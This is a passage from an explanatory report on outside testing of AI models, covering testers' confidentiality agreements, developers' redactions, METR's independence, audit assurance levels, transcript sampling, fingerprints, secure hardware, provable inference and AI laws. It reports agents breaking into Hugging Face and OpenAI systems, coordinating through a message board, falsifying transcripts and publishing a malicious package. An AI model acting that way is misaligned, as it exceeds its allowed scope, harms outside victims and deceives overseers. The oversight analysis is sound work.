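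Anthropic's rules allow exceptions for unreleased models, but Anthropic and the tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. This puts the burden of proof on those who want the connection open. The rules do not define "reliably", and requiring a minimum catch rate on staged violations would make the condition easier to enforce.

### Who answers for a shared environment

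Anthropic and Irregular both contributed to the mismatch between the prompt and the network. Anthropic's new rules make the partner responsible for most of the checking, which is reasonable because the partner controls the machines and can test directly whether they are sealed.

The developer can't hand all responsibility to the tester, because it decides to supply a model without its usual safeguards and knows most about how that model behaves. Anthropic admits that its own monitoring effort had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". A developer could require a record of the completed checks before it gives the tester access to the model. The tester would then be responsible for the accuracy of the record, and the developer for allowing the test to start.

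Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which could prevent another misunderstanding about internet access. Irregular and its customers also need to agree on who acts on a warning. This was difficult even within OpenAI, where one team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July break-in did not understand how significant the board was. OpenAI is now specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

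When a test involves two companies, a warning may also be subject to a confidentiality agreement. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident. Either company should also be able to stop a run without waiting for the other, since the developer can cut off the model and the tester can shut down the machines.

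## What confidentiality agreements let testers say

Outside testers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they examine an unreleased model. The agreement determines what they can publish, who has to approve the text, and whether they can tell readers that the developer removed something. The terms are often secret. Much of what is publicly known about them comes from OpenAI, which has published extracts from its contracts, and METR, which describes its terms in its reports.

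### What the contracts cover

In the contract extracts that OpenAI has published, confidential information includes the terms of the agreement, the tester's own results, and anything the tester learns about the company's business and technology. A tester therefore needs permission even to describe the conditions it works under. Before the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood Research could publish the general scope and terms of their work.

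The extracts do not make clear who owns the results. Depending on the contract, either the tester keeps the right to use them for research and publication, or OpenAI licenses that right back to the tester. In both cases the use must be non-commercial, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before publication. The non-commercial condition suits a university or charity better than a testing company, which may publish results partly to attract customers.

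A model version or snapshot counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date. Results on the final version become easier to publish once it is released, but results on an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version stay confidential because OpenAI does not release those versions. The rule greatly affects security testing, since testers usually measure attack ability on versions with reduced safeguards.

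Under another extract, most information stops being confidential two years after OpenAI disclosed it, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they are secret. This extract seems to come from a different kind of contract, because it refers to a "Researcher" where the others refer to a "Supplier". It also lets researchers publish non-commercial findings about a publicly available version without approval. Two years is a long time in this field. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra only 15 months after METR reviewed GPT-5 in August 2025.

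Testers may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the extracts lets a tester warn the public, an official or a victim on its own initiative, though the full contracts may. If they don't, a tester that found a break-in would depend on the developer to notify the victim.

### The reasons for secrecy

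Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. When it redacted an assessment by METR in November 2026, it said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". People who think AI is developing too fast may welcome these redactions, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Readers who cannot see the missing passages cannot tell which motive mattered more.

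Unrepaired security flaws are a strong reason for secrecy, because a published jailbreak or gap in a company's monitoring helps attackers until the developer fixes it. The reason is much weaker after the fix, so it justifies a delay better than permanent silence. Victims' identities need protection for longer, since naming an organisation that a model broke into may attract other attackers, and the organisation never agreed to take part in a test. A tester can still describe what the model did without naming the organisation.

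Testers with several clients have another reason to be careful, because a statement about one developer can reveal something about another. Irregular waited for its customers' own disclosures before giving its account of the break-ins. In an account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns its staff against confirming in ordinary conversation that they do *not* have access to a model. If they denied having access whenever they lacked it, a refusal to comment would reveal that they had it, so they need to give the same answer in both cases.

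The rules also limit the opinions, both reassuring and alarming, that METR's staff can express. Staff may say that a developer's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But outside official communications, METR asks them not to say that no developer has a model close to having a certain ability, since listeners could take this as inside knowledge.

Testers must also protect what developers give them. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see that model's output. METR also warns about less obvious leaks, including through meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms, poor soundproofing and bets on public prediction markets. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These measures did not prevent every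 lapse, as METR described them in February 2026, shortly before the theft of its API key and the hackers' attempts on its systems.

### Approval, veto and redaction

A developer that may only comment on a draft can point out mistakes, but the tester decides what to change. A developer with a redaction right can remove non-public information, but the tester can still publish the rest of the report. A developer with a right of approval, or a veto, can block the whole report. The table compares developers' powers in six of METR's engagements.

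| METR's engagement | What METR drew on | Developer's power | What the developer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Model, its reasoning, assurances from OpenAI | Approval before publication | Details of the assurances, longer reasoning extracts, context about an interim report |
| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Internal models and non-public information from each company | Redaction; withdrawal without public notice; no approval of the report | Supporting details, which METR flagged only if it considered them highly relevant |
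| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Model, raw reasoning, questionnaire, incident reports | Approval before publication | Nothing that changed METR's conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files | Redaction | Most raw reasoning excerpts, some figures, part of an agent's name |
| Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
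| AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The developer's formal power over a report is a poor guide to how much it removes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review but removed nothing. That review was fairly brief and used a single internal document. In November METR saw far more and Anthropic removed far more, although the published terms mention only redaction, not a veto. A tester that learns more also has more to leave out, so a heavily redacted report may still contain more information than an unredacted one.

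OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5 report had relatively little effect on it. Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions in an online discussion and said that none had affected the conclusions. METR again needed approval for its text on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, from both OpenAI's communications and legal teams. Because communications staff look after a company's public image, their involvement makes it harder to be sure that the review concerned only confidential information.

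OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR explained in the report that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material rather than approve conclusions about safety. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR could freely publish only the parts based on information that was public by then. The understanding held in June, but METR's conclusions were mostly favourable, so this was a weaker test than a harsh conclusion based on non-public evidence would have been.

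A veto also makes published reports hard to interpret as a group. Suppose that a quarter of all reviews are unfavourable and that developers veto half of these. The share of unfavourable reviews among those that appear would be

(0.25 × 0.5) ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.14

Of the reviews readers see, one in seven would be unfavourable instead of one in four, and every published review could truthfully include a statement that the developer had not vetoed it. METR's published reports contain no sign that a developer has ever vetoed one, but the public might never learn of a vetoed report.

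The pilot had a similar weakness. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants could withdraw silently until they approved the use of their non-public information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed, but if a fifth company had joined and then left under these terms, readers could not have learned of it. In other ways, the pilot gave METR more freedom than before. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and received a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy.

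Anthropic gave up its veto when it brought METR's team into its offices in October, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* for the French technology site Clubic. Jurkovic and colleagues' review appeared five days after the arrangement was announced, but Anthropic could still veto it because they had begun it before the arrangement. They said they expected different terms in future.

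### How much a redaction statement reveals

METR now begins some reports with a redaction statement on whether the developer removed anything important. Under its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October 2026, METR has the right to disclose whether a developer used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Without this disclosure, readers could not tell a weak argument from a strong one whose evidence had been removed.

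A developer may have removed details even when the statement is clean. The pilot report states that no additional redacted information was important to the conclusions, except where noted. But the companies had removed a number of details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention them individually because it judged that they were not important enough, a judgement it calls subjective. METR may well have been right, but readers have to rely on its judgement both for the conclusions and for the claim that the missing details would not change them.

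In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Limiting the number of excerpts is an imprecise way to protect secrets, since the risk depends mostly on what each excerpt contains. Paraphrases also make METR's interpretation harder to check. This matters when the subject is a model's motives, because small differences in wording can distinguish a model that misunderstood its task from one that knew it was cheating.

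Where OpenAI removed something important, METR tried to agree with the company on how to describe the gap. METR also accepted suggestions unrelated to secrecy. It corrected mistakes and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. Two months earlier, METR had said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change the tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report. An edit for tone does not necessarily weaken a finding, but readers of the published version cannot compare the two drafts.

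The redaction statement in METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

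Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might interpret ambiguous evidence differently from even a competent tester, so readers lose more when the developer removes it than when the developer removes clear evidence. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

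### Limits on questions, dates and place

An agreement can also limit what a tester finds out. OpenAI and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they worked together and why they joined in. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation and its planned repairs.

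METR could therefore explain the agents' behaviour in great detail but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well. It also had not seen OpenAI's separate report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside its scope. Readers who saw the two reports appear together could easily have assumed that METR had confirmed both.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. After METR questioned how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited the team back for two days in early August, and again in mid-August to provide a more complete set of transcripts. METR believes the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

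OpenAI's invitations to METR for two extra visits are evidence of good faith, since OpenAI could have ended the work after the first visit. They also show how much the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. Working on a developer's premises makes transcripts less likely to leak, but an investigator who notices a gap after leaving may need a new invitation to fill it. METR got the two extra visits because it noticed the gaps while the investigation was still open.

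An agreement may let staff talk to a tester without letting the tester publish what staff say. Anthropic's September 2026 agreement with METR on the Claude break-ins lets METR ask employees for confidential information about events that do not appear in the transcripts, such as who checked the network and what they believed about it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, so it would have ended by late November unless the two organisations extended it. A web search in early December 2026 found no published result. An extension, continuing analysis or a dispute over redactions could explain this, but outsiders cannot tell which.

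### Payment and future invitations

OpenAI promises that testers' pay never depends on their results, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But a paid tester may still worry that the developer won't hire it again. METR avoids part of this problem by accepting no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments.

METR accepts free use of the models. It used about $400,000 worth during the Hugging Face investigation, for which OpenAI also gave it unusually high usage limits. Free usage is less tempting than cash because it cannot pay salaries or build savings. But METR could hardly have analysed so much material in time without it.

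Testers who refuse money from developers still depend on them for access. METR lists 15 evaluation reports on models released since 2023, and produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three involved no company and cover released models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen.

In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR said it was "consciously aware" that the investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admitted that this affected its judgement calls while drafting and editing the report and negotiating the redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

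According to the pilot report, the wish to keep good relationships was one reason for the silent exit and also made METR relatively slow to challenge redactions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on safety or ability. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

A tester can reasonably leave out weak claims if it applies the same standard to flattering and unflattering ones. If it cuts only the unflattering ones, the report as a whole can be too kind even if every remaining sentence is true. METR does not say whether it applied the same standard to both. The missing comparisons also matter, because a customer, investor or legislator may mainly want to know which company manages its agents best. A reader who commented on the pilot report described the underlying problem: "The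 evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

### The dispute over independence

Criticism of METR grew in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company should have embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot remove those supervisors if it dislikes their findings. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answered "No," arguing that METR had too few staff, that it was not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had.

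Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. Gyges thinks that under that standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

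Some evaluators have close ties to AI developers. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. Companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating those developers' models.

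Expert evaluators can still have conflicts of interest. METR's policy, according to its "About" page, is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's embedded team works on Anthropic's premises with Anthropic's equipment, so the arrangement itself makes the team depend on Anthropic operationally to some extent.

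Some critics worry about a different bias. Curi reports that they have singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear a catastrophe caused by AI. An evaluator with friends at a company might be too lenient towards it, but might also be too alarmed about its models because of a prior fear of catastrophe. These biases don't necessarily cancel out, because they can affect different parts of a report.

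METR accepts much of the criticism about authority. It wrote in June that its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol should not be interpreted as "robust formal oversight or accountability", and it said much the same about the pilot. But it argues that voluntary work gives people outside the companies knowledge they would otherwise lack, and lets both sides develop methods before a formal system exists. The Hugging Face report supports this. OpenAI gave the investigators more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts during its own inquiry, and no outsider could have reconstructed the agents' conversations from the damage at Hugging Face.

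METR has also published findings unfavourable to developers. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These reports are good evidence that METR doesn't publish only what its hosts like. They are weaker evidence that it would publish everything it found, because outsiders would not have learned of a case in which a host vetoed publication or METR quietly withdrew.

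The pressure to stay on good terms with a developer mostly encourages testers to be lenient. A criticism that remains after the developer's review is therefore more credible than usual, while a reassuring conclusion deserves more caution, especially if it depends on redacted evidence. METR's reassurances may still be right, and this reasoning is of little help to readers who suspect METR of exaggerating the danger.

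Gyges and METR disagree more about the purpose of the arrangement than about the facts. METR regards it as a way to learn and to build methods, while Gyges fears that companies will use it to avoid real oversight. This danger grows when a company describes embedded evaluators as the main way to verify its commitments. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Axios that the companies' transparency measures were good but insufficient because they were "only based on their goodwill". A legal right of access would answer that objection, but it would not help readers judge the findings if the evidence stayed secret.

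Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack, made that point in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. An auditor needs a clear claim to check and an accepted way to check it. AI companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Even a completely independent evaluator would have to rely heavily on judgement, and other experts could not correct its mistakes without seeing the same evidence. Anthropic said in October that it wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but its redactions in November left the public with METR's conclusions and only a minority of the most informative evidence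 for them.

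## How outsiders can check results they may not see

A reader of a heavily redacted report, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic, may want to check that the tester ran the stated test on the stated model, that the results are complete, and that the conclusion follows from them. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. A developer can change the model after an honest test. An accurate report of ten runs can omit an eleventh in which the model attacked a real company. Experts with the same complete evidence can still disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the risk from automated research.

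Software can help identify a model and show that nobody has altered a record, but judging whether a conclusion follows from the evidence still requires an expert who can read that evidence.

### A second auditor

The most direct way to check secret evidence is for the developer to give a second auditor the same material as the first. The second auditor reaches its own conclusion before reading the first's, and both then publish whether they agree. Readers still do not see the evidence, but they no longer rely on one organisation's judgement. This would be especially useful where the redacted evidence is ambiguous, as it was in METR's November assessment.

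A second auditor helps less if the evidence itself is incomplete. Suppose a developer has a serious safety problem. There is a 10% chance that the files it hands over do not show the problem, and if they do show it, each auditor independently overlooks it 20% of the time. The probabilities of missing the problem are

One auditor: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

Two auditors: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2² ≈ 0.14

Adding more auditors cannot bring the figure below 10%. Auditors therefore need the right to ask for records the developer did not offer, as METR had to when it investigated the Hugging Face attack.

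The two auditors' errors will also be less independent than this if the auditors are former colleagues or hope for work from the same developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to protect independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new job.

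The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain from more demand for audits, though the rules would also restrict them.

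### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas Charnock's access levels describe what a tester can see. The costs below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Basis of the audit | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Auditors' own tests through an API, and largely the company's statements | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
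| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mostly direct evidence: samples of logs, staff interviews, repeats of internal tests | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verified hardware, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

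Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought both might become possible in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

If reports stated an assessment's level, readers would have a better idea of what it could miss. METR's short test of Mythos 5 in June resembled AAL-1, so it could not have caught a company hiding something. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has some features of AAL-3, including continuing access and no payment from Anthropic. But AAL-3 also requires an oversight body that receives the auditors' unredacted reports, and neither METR nor Anthropic has announced one.

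### Random samples of transcripts

AAL-2 auditors work partly from samples, because nobody can read every transcript. Suppose a tester has misreported 5% of its transcripts, for example by recording a success as a failure. The probability that a random sample of 60 contains none of them is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If the auditor checks 60 transcripts and finds no error, it can be about 95% confident that the tester misreported fewer than 5% of all transcripts. This holds whether there are 10,000 transcripts or 10 million. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300.

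The calculation fails if the developer chooses the sample. A developer that knows which transcripts are wrong can hand over 60 correct ones, and the auditor will miss the problem. To prevent this, the developer should first finalize a complete numbered list of runs. The auditor then picks numbers at random, using a source that neither side controls, and receives the full transcripts for those numbers.

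The auditor must also recognise an error when reading it. If it notices only 80% of misreported transcripts, the chance of finding nothing in the sample of 60 rises to

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.09

Reading transcripts carefully takes a lot of work. Sixty transcripts as long as the one in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package would contain more than 100,000 actions.

Sampling is good for checking a success rate, since misreporting 5% of runs can change the rate by at most five percentage points. It is very poor at finding rare events such as break-ins. A random sample of 60 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had only about a 0.3% chance of including any of the six bad ones, so an auditor looking for break-ins needs an automated search of every record.

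Sampling from the list also cannot reveal a run that is missing from it. To find such runs, the auditor can compare the list with records kept for other purposes, such as the API's usage logs or the bill for computing power. If the logs show 10,400 runs and the list has 10,000, the other 400 need an explanation.

### Published fingerprints

A developer can lock in its list of runs without publishing it by using a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

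The tester publishes a fingerprint of its transcripts when the test ends. An auditor who later gets access to the transcripts computes the fingerprint again, and if the two match, nobody has edited the transcripts since. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about a long transcript. For a short file containing only "pass" or "fail", an outsider could compute both fingerprints and see which one matches, so the tester should add random characters to the file before computing its fingerprint.

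One fingerprint can also cover many transcripts. The tester computes a fingerprint for each, combines them in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one is left. Each round roughly halves the number of fingerprints, so 141,006 transcripts take 18 rounds. An auditor who receives one transcript needs only 18 other fingerprints, less than a kilobyte of data, to confirm that it belonged to the original set. The auditor can check a random sample of 60 this way without receiving the other 140,946.

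Fingerprints are easy to produce, but they show only that a record hasn't changed since its fingerprint was published. The record may have been false from the start, like the transcripts that some of OpenAI's agents falsified, and its fingerprint would still match. If testers publish a fingerprint of their test plan beforehand, an auditor can compare the plan with the results to check for missing runs.

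Developers can also publish a fingerprint of a model's weights. If the tested model and the released one have the same fingerprint, they are the same model. However, outsiders still have to trust that the computer answering their questions is running those weights.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can certify what they are running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how companies use them to assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts:

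1. The company publishes its source code and the fingerprint of the program built from it.
2. It runs the program in a protected part of the machine, which the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter.
3. The hardware signs a certificate stating which code is running there.
4. The customer checks the certificate against the published fingerprint before sending an encrypted prompt.
5. Public logs keep the certificates, so an auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

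A tester could use the same method to prove that a particular test program ran with particular weights, as long as the certificate covered both. The protection could also keep a tester's questions secret from the developer's staff. Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) have published a report on processing encrypted data that only servers able to prove they are trustworthy can read, and a tester could send the questions to such a server.

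Secure hardware slows a model far less than cryptographic proof does. Reviewing the software is the greater burden, because the certificate identifies the code without showing that it is safe. Miller describes two failures from autumn 2026. One provider had left a server in a development mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, the protection worked, but attackers used a flaw in the program running inside it. Four volunteer reviews of a third service, one of them Miller's own, missed a weakness that could have let the service read its users' answers. Outsiders must also trust the chip's manufacturer.

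### Cryptographic proof of which model answered

Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a developer commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Inference means running a model to get an answer.

The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties the developer to one exact set of weights. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), this takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. For each request, the developer then runs a second program that proves the committed weights produced the answer.

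Proofs of this kind turn the whole calculation into a large set of equations and encode it so that any error shows up in many places. The checker tests a few places at random and, if the calculation is wrong, is almost certain to find an error. Random numbers mixed into the proof keep the weights secret.

Anthropic and its academic partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these figures:

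| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on one high-end graphics processor | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra computing | About 72 times that of normal use, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is a large improvement. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) said in February that the best such proofs were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

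FlashProve is nevertheless unsuitable for long hacking tests. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, and an agent attacking a network has to keep a much longer history in view. Even without that limit, proving one of UK AISI's longest runs, at 100 million tokens, would take

100,000,000 ÷ 110 ≈ 909,000 seconds

or about ten and a half days on one processor. A tester could reduce the cost by demanding proofs for only a random sample of requests, chosen after the developer has committed to its answers.

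The proof also depends on the software being correct. The team proved that the protocol is sound in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Pogorelec points out that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people have to compare them by hand.

Methods that need less computation give weaker evidence. *TOPLOC*, a method from 2025, records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it writes. Someone else can then use them to check whether the model or prompt has changed, with a fraction of the original computation. The checker needs a copy of the model, so the method is better suited to models with published weights, or to auditors inside the company, than to members of the public. AAL-2 auditors would instead build a statistical signature from the model's typical answers and compare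 it with the released product's.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could use such a proof to tell whether earlier test results still apply. This works poorly for tests of attack ability, because testers often use a helpful-only version whose weights differ from the product's, so the commitments to the two sets of weights will not match even if everyone is honest. A proof can show which version the tester used, but an expert must still judge what its score implies about the model on sale.

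The table shows how far each method answers the three questions a reader may have.

| Method | Stated test on stated model | Complete results | Sound conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second auditor with full access | Partly, if it repeats some tests | Partly, if it can request any record | Yes, as far as experts can judge |
| Random sample of transcripts | Partly | Only for runs on the list | No |
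| Published fingerprints | Only that files have not changed | Only if the tester registered its runs beforehand | No |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the software is safe and the chip trustworthy | No | No |
| Provable inference | The model, but not the test environment | No | No |

None of the technical methods on its own would have detected the open connection in Irregular's environments. For example, even a perfect proof that Opus 4.7 wrote a command would not show whether the company it attacked was real.

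### What the law already requires

These methods depend on the developer's cooperation unless a law compels it. The European Union goes furthest. Developers that sign its Code of Practice commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, and to providing the appropriate access that Charnock and colleagues tried to define. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter because evaluators are scarce.

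The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on these models. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities: two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for some other harms.

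California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must state in the report how far they involved outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by saying that it used none. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

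SB 53 also lets a developer remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redactions were justified, even though the public cannot.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably not have met these definitions.

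The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It says the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Like SB 53, it does not require them to hire an outside tester.

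### Proposals in Washington

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor for a brief AAL-1 review or for years of AAL-3 access.

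A coalition of campaign groups had already told the Senate that voluntary measures were not enough. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), the groups argued that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits under standards set by the government.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills would partly achieve this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

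| Bill | Who would test | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Binding safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Blocking dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

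Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer could not end evaluators' access if it disliked their findings, as Anthropic can with METR's team. Evaluators could also examine a model before the developer's own staff began to use it. The public might still learn little, since the American government's institute had stopped publishing its reports by August. The reliability of independent organisations would depend heavily on who chose and paid them, because a developer that can pick its own verifier has a reason to pick a lenient one.

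Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

### The British Parliament's request

In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks, including no legal power to access models, no independent verification of safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. The committee praised UK AISI, but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree.

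Nine days later the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's own contribution to research. White (2026), replying for Anthropic on 4 December, broadly agreed with these conclusions but refused to hand over the report, again citing the risk of helping competitors. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

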